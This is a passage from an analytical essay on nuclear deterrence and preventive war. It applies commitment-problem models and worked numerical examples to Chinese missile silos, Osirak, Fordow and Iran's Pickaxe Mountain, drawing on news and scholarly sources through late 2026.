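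Many in Washington see a more ambitious "sprint toward parity" with the United States. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, disagrees. Drawing on Chinese sources, he argues that since the 1960s China's leaders have sized their force according to whom they regarded as the main adversary. On his account, they are applying an old strategy to the United States, a more demanding opponent than the one they planned for in the 1980s.

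The Pentagon's annual report of December 2025 gives the most recent official count of loaded silos. It estimates that China has "likely loaded more than 100" of the new silos with DF-31-class missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists notes that the previous year's edition said only that China had loaded some. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads through 2024 and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads and the United States roughly 3,700.

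On these numbers, China cannot yet disarm the United States. A hundred missiles with one warhead each could not hit all 400 Minuteman silos or any submarines at sea. Filling all 320 silos with three-warhead missiles would take 960 warheads, far more than China's whole stockpile today but within what the Pentagon expects it to have by 2030. The number of missiles loaded so far also does not show whether China is playing a shell game, because a country that meant to leave two-thirds of its silos empty would look the same at this point as one that was a third of the way through filling them.

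The Pentagon says the loaded silos "are very likely intended" to let China fire back before American warheads land. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile about 90 seconds after launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes (Andrew Erickson 2025, quoting the Pentagon's report). An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, so Chinese leaders would have some time to decide whether to fire back.

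A government that plans to fire on warning gives up the time to wait that a hard silo was supposed to provide, perhaps because it doubts that the silo would survive an attack. China may also be hedging against that doubt in other ways. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) describes new military sites in the same region. The Tribune's *Chinas opaque nuclear-weapon ambitions raise red flags* reports more than 80 concrete pads at each of two of these sites, apparently for truck-mounted launchers.

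Beijing's secrecy makes the worst interpretation easier to believe. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Chinese officials call reports of a military buildup an effort to "smear and defame China", and a draft of the Pentagon report found no Chinese interest in arms control talks.

### Can any silo still survive?

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that accuracy has made hardening much less useful everywhere. Deterrence has long relied on the impossibility of destroying an entire arsenal in a first strike, and they think new technology is ending this. In a summary for the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now. In the kill-probability formula, that change requires LR/CEP to rise about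 fivefold, so the fourfold improvement in the worked example is not extreme.

If each warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo, one warhead aimed at each of 320 silos would leave about 32 intact, and two at each would leave about three. Hiding missiles among empty silos means an attacker must target the empty ones too, but the United States has enough warheads to do that.

Lieber and Press add that accuracy makes other parts of an attack easier, and Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains two of them. If no warhead misses, the first to arrive either destroys the silo or has failed before exploding, so a second can follow without the risk of being destroyed by the first one's explosion. An accurate attacker can also use smaller weapons and explode them high enough to avoid most fallout. Fewer civilians would die, which might make a first strike more tempting. Lieber and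 Press think hiding the missiles is no longer a sure alternative, since better sensors make trucks and submarines easier to find. They want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid further cuts to its arsenal, because a smaller arsenal gives an enemy fewer targets to destroy.

Most critics of Lieber and Press accept their point about silos but deny that it matters much. In 2018 the physicist Alvin Saperstein objected that they had shown no serious threat to missile submarines, which could retaliate whatever happened on land. In an accompanying letter, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT wrote that only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in silos. China's three silo fields have since weakened that argument. Carr and MacDonald's other objection, that Lieber and Press listed improvements in finding missiles without a comparable account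 of improvements in hiding them, has held up better. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) similarly found no valid technical basis for Lieber and Press's claim as it applied to American submarines.

Lieber and Press replied to Saperstein and the MIT critics that the United States had at times followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. They also cited a 1976 article in which John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin had calmed fears about vulnerable arsenals by listing the breakthroughs a disarming strike would need. Lieber and Press wrote that all of those breakthroughs have now happened. Ludvik thinks they have the trends right but may exaggerate how far those trends have gone. Secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War evidence about submarines, and they admit that their analysis of North Korea's roads does not carry over directly to countries as large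 as Russia and China.

Strategists also disagree about how many weapons need to survive. Some hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters because no attacker can be sure of destroying all of it, a view described in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*. *Comments on “The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability”*, Frank von Hippel's 2017 reply to Lieber and Press, opens with a remark by William Perry, a member of the Scowcroft Commission who later became secretary of defence. Perry said the real danger of the Cold War was that the two governments would blunder into a nuclear war, not that one would launch a surprise attack.

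### What a silo needs in order to reassure

If a rival can improve its guidance enough to destroy a silo within a few years, the silo does not reassure for long. Its owner needs either to harden it faster than the rival's accuracy improves, which the cube rule makes very expensive, or to have submarines and bombers that are not vulnerable in the same way. American silos had lost most of their protection by 1983, but submarines and bombers still made attacking them a bad gamble.

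The number of warheads per missile matters more than the thickness of the concrete because it determines whether attackers use up more missiles than they destroy.

Whether a silo's missiles alarm a rival also depends on the rival's own forces. The SS-18s were alarming partly because the United States had put so many of its accurate weapons in silos. They would have been much less useful in a first strike against a country that kept all its nuclear weapons on undetectable submarines. The silo's owner must also be willing to wait after a warning of an attack, because a missile it would fire on warning is dangerous however well the silo protects it.

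When these conditions failed, rivals mostly built weapons of their own or asked for talks, and nobody bombed the silos. Ludvik observes that no crisis between a great power and a small nuclear state has ended in a disarming strike either, although stronger governments considered such strikes and the smaller arsenals were often vulnerable. He attributes this mainly to the weaker side's conventional forces, but also to alliances, norms and geography. His explanation is a reason not to give concrete too much credit for the safety of silos.

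## How burying a production plant sets a deadline for attack

A rival watching an enrichment plant go underground could safely wait if it trusted the owner to make only reactor fuel. Theories of preventive war explain why that trust is hard to establish, even between governments that understand each other well.

### Why both sides can want a deal and not get one

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war is costly, two governments that agree about who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail, in this account, is the commitment problem, in which the settlement may rest on a promise that one side will have good reason to break later.

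Suppose two countries are dividing something that yields a benefit of 1 every year, and each values next year's benefit at nine-tenths of this year's. The whole stream is then worth 10. A war would destroy a fifth of it, leaving 8 for the winner. Country B would have an 80 percent chance of winning today, but it expects that chance to fall to 20 percent next year. (The numbers here and in the later examples are illustrative.)

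If B attacks now, it can expect 6.4 and its rival, A, can expect 1.6. Both would do better under a settlement that gave B seven-tenths of the benefit every year, which would be worth 7 to B and 3 to A. But B's leaders can foresee that next year A could expect 6.4 from a war and would no longer accept 3. The most A can credibly offer is all of this year's benefit and, from next year on, whatever is left after A takes the 6.4 it could get by fighting. That is worth about 4.2 to B today, less than the 6.4 it can expect from attacking, so B attacks.

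Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power must be to cause war. If B expected its chance of winning to fall only to 60 percent, A could credibly offer it about 7.1, so B would have no reason to fight. For governments that care almost as much about the future as about the present, the odds of winning must shift by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a fifth, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. A country can accept a smaller or slower decline because its rival can keep offering it enough to keep the peace.

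B, as the declining state, "fears the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's phrase, even if its leaders don't think A is unusually greedy or expect A to attack. Fearon gives the example of the war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had controlled much of the region's oil, it could have driven hard bargains with a country that depended on that oil. A government may likewise fear a neighbour's bomb because of what the neighbour could then demand or get away with.

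German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might in principle have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was not worth proposing because nobody could have enforced it. The fear probably made German leaders more willing to risk a war, though he does not think it produced the First World War by itself.

The rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. The owner of an enrichment plant could, for instance, send its enriched uranium abroad or stop digging. The declining state can also solve it if it can commit to fighting later rather than giving in to larger demands, because it would then keep its bargaining position and not need to attack now. Burial removes this second option, since a government can hardly threaten to bomb the centrifuges next year if everyone knows its bombs will no longer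 reach them.

### When the rival cannot see inside

In Fearon's model, nobody chooses the shifts in the balance of power, but governments do choose to build enrichment plants. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters the government from making it, and there is no war. If the rival cannot see it, the government may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the government is arming.

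Burying an enrichment plant makes an attack on it less likely to succeed, which weakens the threat that would have deterred a country from building it. Burial also hides what the centrifuges are doing, but the digging is much harder to hide. A rival may therefore know fairly well when it will lose its chance to attack without knowing whether it needs to attack.

Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models governments that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but that models in which everyone foresees the shift predict too many of them. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. A government that suspects secret arming may attack to be safe, but one that is unsure whether the balance of power will turn against it has less reason to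 attack soon.

### The closing window in numbers

The effect of burial is easiest to see when a rival watching an enrichment plant can attack either now or later. The rival loses L = 100 if the owner breaks out, which the rival thinks will happen with probability p = 0.3. It loses c = 15 if it attacks, whether or not the attack works. An attack works with probability q1 now and q2 later. If the rival waits, it will learn what the owner intends in time to attack.

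Attacking now costs the rival

c + (1 − q1)pL

on average, since it pays for the attack in any case and still suffers the loss if the attack fails and the owner breaks out. Waiting costs

p × min(L, (1 − q2)L + c).

A rival that waits loses nothing if the owner turns out to be harmless. If the owner does break out, the rival either accepts the loss or attacks then, whichever harms it less.

| | q1 | q2 | Cost of attacking now | Cost of waiting | Attack now if p is above |
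|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burial | 0.9 | 0.9 | 18 | 7.5 | 1 (never) |
| Burial under way | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 | 28.5 | about 0.18 |
| Burial complete | 0.2 | 0.2 | 39 | 28.5 | 1 (never) |

If the plant is not buried, waiting is much better than attacking now. An attack would work just as well later, and the rival would need to launch it only if the owner actually broke out. Even a very suspicious rival should wait unless it is certain that the owner will break out.

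Starting to bury a plant does not change what a rival would lose by attacking now, but it almost quadruples what the rival would lose by waiting. An 18 percent suspicion that the owner wants a bomb is now enough to justify an attack, even if neither the owner's intentions nor the rival's view of them has changed.

Once the plant is deep underground, an attack would probably fail, so the rival is again better off waiting, though its position is worse than before the digging began. The danger of attack is therefore greatest during construction, when the rival can still destroy the plant but expects to lose that ability.

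If a later attack would still be worth making, the rival should attack now when p is greater than c / (c + L(q1 − q2)). The plant's depth matters only through q1 − q2. At a suspicion of 0.3, attacking now is better only if the chance of success would fall by more than 35 percentage points, for example from a q1 of 0.9 to a q2 below 0.55.

The fall matters only if it happens before the rival learns what the owner intends. A slow excavation under a government whose intentions soon become clear may never produce a fall of 35 points in time, but a quick one under a secretive government can, even if the finished plant is no deeper. The owner could also reduce the danger by finishing the tunnels before it has anything worth bombing to put in them, although a rival that guessed their purpose would then have a reason to bomb the tunnels.

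### Barak's "zone of immunity"

In February 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, told a conference at Herzliya that Iran was about to enter an "immunity zone", according to Jewish Journal's *Israel* (2012). Iran was preparing to enrich uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom. The Jerusalem Post's *Barak* describes the zone as the point at which Iran would have moved everything it needed for a nuclear weapon too far underground for Israeli weapons to be effective. Barak's own definition, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Would We Know if Iran Decides to Build a Bomb?*, also included the protection Iran would gain by adding centrifuges, enriched uranium and sites until Israel "might not be technically capable of launching a surgical operation".

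A senior American official summed up the Israeli case in *US and Israel Split on Speed of Iran Threat*, a New York Times report that Truthout republished. Once Iran had an "impregnable breakout capability", he said, it made no difference to the Israelis whether a weapon would take six months or five years. The two-step example also leaves out how long a breakout would take, because a rival that cannot stop the breakout gains little from a longer warning.

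Barak thought Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was putting off an order to build a bomb until Iran's plants were safe. If so, the absence of an order was not reassuring, because Khamenei would give it only when nobody could act against it. The Council on Foreign Relations post objected that American intelligence would lose its clearest warning sign if Washington accepted this reasoning. An attack would then target a capability that might one day lead to a weapon, rather than a weapons programme.

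Obama administration officials disagreed with Barak about what could still be done after the deadline. The Pentagon acknowledged that its best bunker-busting bombs could not reach the plant near Qom, so the officials were not relying on a later raid there. One official called the zone "an ill-defined term". Another said the United States and its partners could slow Iran down by cutting off its oil revenues, or by attacking the factories that supplied centrifuge parts and the places where Iranians would turn the uranium into a weapon. If any of these worked, losing the ability to bomb one enrichment hall would matter much less than Barak supposed.

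Experts also disputed how safe the mountain was. The journalist Joby Warrick reported that the plant was more vulnerable than most people believed. The blog emptywheel quoted his report and went too far in concluding that this destroyed the whole concept, because a rival still has to act on its best guess. But doubt about how well the rock protects the plant does weaken the case for attacking early. In the example, suppose the rival sees an even chance that the finished plant will be as exposed as it is today, with q2 at 0.9 instead of 0.2. Waiting then has an expected loss of 18, the same as attacking now.

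Barak's deadline also moved. He told CNN that "probably three quarters" remained before nobody could do anything practical, according to The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*. In a later account published in Tablet, he recalled that Israel had expected the zone to begin late in 2012. By November of that year he was talking about "next spring or early summer", according to a commentator in The Jewish Press (2012), who thought Israel might have refined its estimate. At the end of the Bush administration, Israeli officials had spoken of an equally vague "point of no return".

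A deadline that moves may still be real, since construction falls behind schedule and intelligence improves. But Israel also had a reason to announce an early deadline, because the sooner Iran was expected to become immune to attack, the more pressure other countries faced to impose tough sanctions quickly. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a date was an honest estimate or a way to apply pressure. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) recounts that in 2011 and 2012 Israel repeatedly indicated that it might soon attack on its own, before Iran's programme became too resilient.

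There does seem to have been planning behind the warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015) relays a taped interview in which Barak described three occasions between 2010 and 2012 when plans to attack fell through for different reasons. Israel's security chiefs were divided. In the Tablet account, Barak complains that the armed forces' chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, doubted that Israel had the capacity for a workable attack. If Ashkenazi was right, q1 was already low and there was no window for attack to close. Sherwood's *Ehud Barak Restates Case for Military Strike on Iran!* (2012) reports that Yuval Diskin, a former head of the Shin Bet security service, accused the country's leaders of misleading the public about the consequences of an attack.

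Israel let Barak's deadline pass without attacking, and Fordow was not bombed until 2025. Its immunity had turned out to depend on which country's bombs were used, and when. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, used the same argument in March 2026 to explain the next round of attacks. In Ynet's *Netanyahu*, he says Iran had started building underground bunkers that would have made its missile and nuclear programmes "immune within months". Business Today's *‘We struck because…’* notes that he and President Trump had claimed a historic victory after the 2025 attack and said it had "obliterated" the nuclear programme.

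### What the calculation leaves out

The example treats a successful attack as final, but bombing a plant does not remove the engineers' knowledge, and the owner can rebuild. In June 2026 Netanyahu described a delay, saying that Israel had pushed Iran's nuclear threat back "for years" (Eichner 2026, *Netanyahu*). Suppose a successful attack spares the rival only half of the loss because the owner starts again. The rival's loss is then 31.5 if it attacks now and 30 if it waits, so it should wait even though burial is under way. The attack may also lead the owner to rebuild deeper. By Netanyahu's account, Iran did so after June 2025, so the first attack helped create the second deadline.

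Retaliation adds to an attacker's losses. *Restraining an Ally* records the fear in Washington that an Israeli attack would start a regional war and damage American interests. In the example, with burial under way, the rival should stop preferring an attack once c passes 27, less than twice the original figure. A regional war could easily raise c by that much. Governments also tend to underestimate such losses when they expect a short war.

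Allies can make waiting safer, because a plant that one country's bombs can't reach may be within reach of another's. According to The Jewish Press, citing an interview in the Daily Telegraph, Barak worried that once Iran entered the zone of immunity, Israel could no longer deal with the threat independently and would have to trust others. The Jewish Press commentator thought a binding American assurance was impossible, because President Obama did not know whether he would still be in office the following spring, and a newly elected president would probably avoid dramatic operations for a year. Fearon's commitment problem thus exists between allies too. The American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, had promised a pro-Israel audience in March 2012 that "we will act" if everything else failed, as The Washington Institute noted, but he could not speak for his successors.

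A promise like Panetta's can still give a rival a reason to wait. Suppose an ally has bombs that would destroy the finished plant nine times in ten, and the rival loses the same 15 whether it or the ally attacks. Waiting is then the better choice as long as the rival thinks the ally is more likely than not to keep its word.

The case for waiting depends heavily on the assumption that waiting reveals the owner's intentions. If the rival would notice only half of breakouts in time, the expected loss from waiting is 18.75 even without burial, slightly more than from attacking now. Barak's view of Khamenei is close to this case. A government that expects no useful warning gains little by waiting, so even a modest amount of digging can lead it to attack.

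The rival may also be wrong about the owner. At a suspicion of 0.3, seven out of ten owners would never have broken out, and a rival following the rule would attack all of them. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to end weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. The example assigns such an attack a loss of 15, which leaves out what the victims suffer and the possibility that an owner with no plans for a bomb decides after the attack that it needs one.

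### Why most silos set no deadline

If a country already has nuclear weapons that can retaliate, a rival cannot prevent breakout by attacking its silos, because breakout has already happened. If the rival waits, it loses some chance of disarming the country, but that chance matters less once hardening has made the country less likely to attack.

Attacking would also bring enormous harm on the rival. In the example, once c exceeds 90, the rival should not attack even if it is certain that it will otherwise suffer the loss it wants to prevent. Retaliation by a few dozen surviving missiles would put c far above 90.

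Fearon's article explains the difference in another way. Suppose two countries would each be more likely to win a war by striking first. A settlement between them can last only if the gap between a country's chance of winning when it attacks and its chance when it defends is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war. If war would cost each side 5 percent of what they are disputing, the combined cost is 10 percent. If striking first raises a country's chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent, the gap is 20 points, and no settlement can last. If both countries harden their forces and the gap shrinks to 5 points, many settlements can last.

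Powell treats the danger of a first strike as the same problem as preventive war. A government with exposed missiles that keeps negotiating gives the other side the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Hardening both sides' missiles makes that shift small, but burying an enrichment plant causes a shift of its own, because the rival can then no longer stop the plant's owner from building a bomb.

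A country building its first silos, unlike an established nuclear power, gives a rival a reason to attack before they are finished. Suppose the country has ten missiles standing in the open, and the rival could destroy each with a probability of 98 percent. The rival then has about an 82 percent chance of destroying all ten and avoiding retaliation. If the country moves the missiles into silos and the probability for each falls to 50 percent, the chance of destroying all ten falls to about one in a thousand. During construction, the rival therefore has the same reason to hurry as one watching a country move its centrifuges into a mountain.

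In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. If the cost became unbearable, he wrote, the United States would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate". Powell quotes the letter to illustrate a motive for war that differs from the commitment problem, since Eisenhower apparently expected deterrence to work and worried about paying for it forever. But his opportunity to attack would also have disappeared as the Soviet force grew.

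He did not start that war, and the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. These cases show that governments notice when their chance to destroy a small nuclear force is running out, but can still choose not to attack. By the time China began its large silo fields in the desert, it already had missiles in older silos and on trucks, so bombing the construction sites would not have disarmed it.

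## What rivals did about buried nuclear plants

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear plants or materials in countries that had no nuclear weapons. Most came during ongoing wars, as when the Allies raided a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's atomic project. Israel carried out the only two peacetime attacks before 2025, against a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Governments also planned several attacks but never carried them out.

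If burying a plant provokes rivals, they should have attacked buried plants more often than exposed ones. Whether the owner already had the bomb should matter more than burial if rivals mainly fear a new nuclear power. The table lists the main cases outside general wars.

| Plant | Underground? | Did the owner have nuclear weapons? | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk-26, Soviet Union, begun 1950 | Yes | Yes, since 1949 | No attack |
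| Chinese plants, 1960–64 | No | No | The United States considered an attack |
| Dimona, Israel, 1967 | Partly | Not yet, or only just | Egypt planned an attack |
| Plant 816, China, begun 1967 | Yes | Yes, since 1964 | No attack |
| Chinese plants, 1969 | Mostly not | Yes | The Soviet Union considered an attack |
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | No | No | Israel bombed it |
| Yongbyon, North Korea, 1994 | No | Probably not | The United States considered an attack |
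| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | No, but disguised | No | Israel bombed it |
| Natanz and Fordow, Iran, 2025 | Yes | No | Israel and the United States bombed them |
| Pickaxe Mountain, Iran, 2025–26 | Yes | No | American threats, but no attack by late November 2026 |

### Osirak and the hidden programme that followed

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a research reactor, known as Osirak or Osiraq. Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, French technicians were to work at the reactor every day, and international inspectors would visit. But Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", as the political scientist Dan Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*.

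In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a French factory, damaging the cores for Iraq's reactor before delivery. Iranian jets slightly damaged the reactor in 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Iraq's reactor stood above ground, and Israeli bombs could have reached it just as easily a year later. Israel was in a hurry because Iraq was about to start running it. According to an article in Air Force Magazine (2012), a raid after that would have spread radioactive fallout across Baghdad. A rival can therefore lose its chance to strike even if a plant is never buried, once the plant is too dangerous to bomb.

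Iraq was probably not close to a bomb. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam would have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. But shortly after the raid, the Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium at Osirak for one warhead, even if it had evaded every inspection. Reiter thinks the inspectors or the French technicians would have noticed, and that France would then have cut off the fuel.

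In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found from new Iraqi sources that the raid on Osirak set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq had wanted Osirak to give its scientists the know-how they would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor that inspectors did not watch.

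Accounts differ on whether the weapons programme began with the raid. The Iraqi scientist Jafar Dhia Jafar says in his memoir that it did, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005). Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb as early as December 1979. Both accounts may be right, since Saddam could have given the order before he provided the money and staff to carry it out. After the raid, he committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and funds at Iraq's main nuclear centre, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

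Israeli leaders drew the opposite lesson. In 1990, as American aircraft gathered in Saudi Arabia to face Iraq, they credited the raid with keeping nuclear weapons out of Saddam's hands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*. Iraq had no bomb when war came the following January, but it might not have had one without the raid either. Its programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost a war, which no Israeli planner could have counted on in 1981.

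Israel's raid destroyed one reactor that foreigners could visit, but it also left Iraq's rivals knowing much less about its nuclear programme. Reiter describes Saddam as pushing the programme "underground", mainly in the sense of hiding it from the outside world. History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* describes the later plants as literally buried and scattered around the country, but its figures for the programme come from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose public statements have varied. In the 1991 war, ten years after the raid, the Americans were looking for an unknown number of plants, and some escaped bombing partly because the Americans did not know they existed or where they were.

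### Natanz and Fordow

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, with its main halls underground. In 2009 Iran disclosed a second plant, Fordow. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps thought Iran had probably learned from Osirak. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) points out that Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one location, while Iran had spread its programme over many. Iran might also have secret sites that an attacker would not know to target, and it had enough trained people to rebuild fairly quickly.

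Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said in November 2026 that Iran had built underground because the United States and Israel were threatening to attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it is plausible given the attack on Osirak. It also doesn't rule out the Israeli view that Iran was protecting a route to a bomb, since either motive would be a reason to build underground.

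Because Fordow was buried so deep, Washington had a large say in Israel's plans, as Barak had feared. Only the United States had a 30,000-pound bomb designed for targets that deep, and the bombers to carry it. Israeli leaders who wanted to destroy the plant from the air had to wait until the Pentagon was confident its bombs could reach it and a president was willing to use them.

Iran's rivals waited until June 2025 to attack its buried nuclear plants. Israel attacked on 13 June, and American aircraft and missiles struck Fordow, Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan about a week later. Arab News' *Is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?* also lists an unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak, centrifuge factories, laboratories and dozens of other sites as targets.

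This timing does not fit the closing-window model very well. In that model an attack is most likely while the owner is still digging, but Fordow had been in its mountain for more than fifteen years. The main change was that an attack had become more likely to succeed, because the Americans had improved their bomb and Israeli air raids in October 2024 had badly damaged Iran's air defences. The Israelis could expect Iran to close this new window by repairing those defences.

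### How much the bombs achieved

President Trump announced that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment plants. Three days later, a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay to Iran's program at a few months. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the delay would be years. Trump called the early intelligence inconclusive and spoke of a delay of decades, and a week later the Pentagon's spokesman estimated one to two years. Croucher (2026) cites these conflicting claims in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* to argue that uncertainty now protects Iran better than granite does. An attacker cannot easily confirm success or rule out that something survived, and has to defend its claims politically at home.

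Some of the estimates may measure different things. Replacing a wrecked centrifuge hall could take years, while making a single bomb from whatever machines and uranium survived might take much less time. The leaked assessment was made very early, and the officials who claimed years or decades had ordered the attack or were defending it. The one-to-two-year figure came later than the others, but it came from the Pentagon, which was not neutral either.

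The length of the delay matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to attack again. In the previous section's example, an attack was no longer worth making if success spared the rival only half of its loss. If the June 2025 attacks caused a delay of a few months, they probably were not worth making either. If the delay was two years, whether they were worth making depends on what the attackers did with the time.

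Nobody outside Iran has been able to settle the question, because Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed plants. *Iran refuses inspection of nuclear sites until IAEA provides new guidelines* (Tawfeeq, CNN, 2025) reported that the plants' exact condition was still unclear six months after the strikes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, had last located 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent at those sites. *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the agency still did not know what had become of the uranium. The agency estimates that this stock, if enriched further, could be enough for up to ten weapons.

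The bombing very likely lengthened Iran's breakout time, which American intelligence had estimated at probably less than a week. It also left outsiders unable to estimate that time reliably, because they no longer know how much uranium Iran can reach or how many centrifuges it has left.

### A second war and a deeper mountain

The next war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Reports differ on how heavily the attackers struck nuclear plants. AFP's *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026) says nuclear facilities were again among the targets. But The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* (2026) says there had been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. Both can be true if the 2026 strikes on those sites were limited.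 Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026) says American forces concentrated on other targets.

In June 2026 Iran and the United States reached an interim agreement. Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, the United States was to waive some sanctions, and they had 60 days to negotiate a broader deal, according to WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026). Diluting the stock would have eased the commitment problem. Within days the two sides contradicted each other about whether inspectors would see the bombed plants. By November the talks were deadlocked, and Iran said no inspector would enter the plants until the war had permanently ended.

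Attention had meanwhile moved to a tunnel complex just south of Natanz, which Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. Iran began work there in 2020 and said it would make centrifuges inside. Analysts estimate parts of it lie 80 to 100 metres under granite, possibly deeper than Fordow and beyond the reach of the most powerful conventional bombs. The attackers did not strike it in 2025 or 2026, and no inspector has visited. Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there after the June 2025 strikes.

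Six years of satellite pictures show that construction at Pickaxe Mountain rose sharply during 2026, to the highest level in the site's history, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. His inspectors could not enter them, so he was probably relying on outside observation. If he is right, Iran has left the damaged plants in ruins and put its effort into a site that bombs may not reach.

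Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, argues that the chance to destroy Pickaxe Mountain may already have shrunk, and suggests sealing its entrances instead. Four days before the war began, a Pentagon official signed a $1.2 million emergency contract to repair an underground test site in New Mexico. Three sources told CNN that the planned test concerned Iran's deepest facilities. If the United States develops a bomb that can reach them, it will have another chance to destroy them.

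Trump has threatened the mountain repeatedly since July 2026 and tied its fate to the negotiations. In early November he told a television interviewer that attacking it was "not a big deal" and could be done within an hour. Later that month his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said military action was no longer needed because sanctions and other economic pressure were hurting Iran so badly, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Trump may be holding back because the bombs would fail, because he thinks the pressure is working, or because the threat is more useful to him than the attack. As of late November the mountain was intact, as the closing-window model predicts for a plant that is already too deep.

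In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, drew attention to another deeply buried Iranian site at Behjatabad, about 62 kilometres from both Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. Visible work there had begun in December 2025. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said the site might be a missile base, because its location and entrances resemble those of known ones, but that it was too early to tell (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). A missile base would protect Iran's ability to hit back, and an enrichment plant might protect a breakout, but the road and tunnel visible in satellite pictures so far could belong to either.

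### China's exposed plants

In the early 1960s, American officials watched China, a hostile state without nuclear weapons, build the plants to make them. The main plants stood above ground, and the United States was by far the stronger power. If rivals always attacked when a country was about to produce its first nuclear weapons, the United States would have attacked China.

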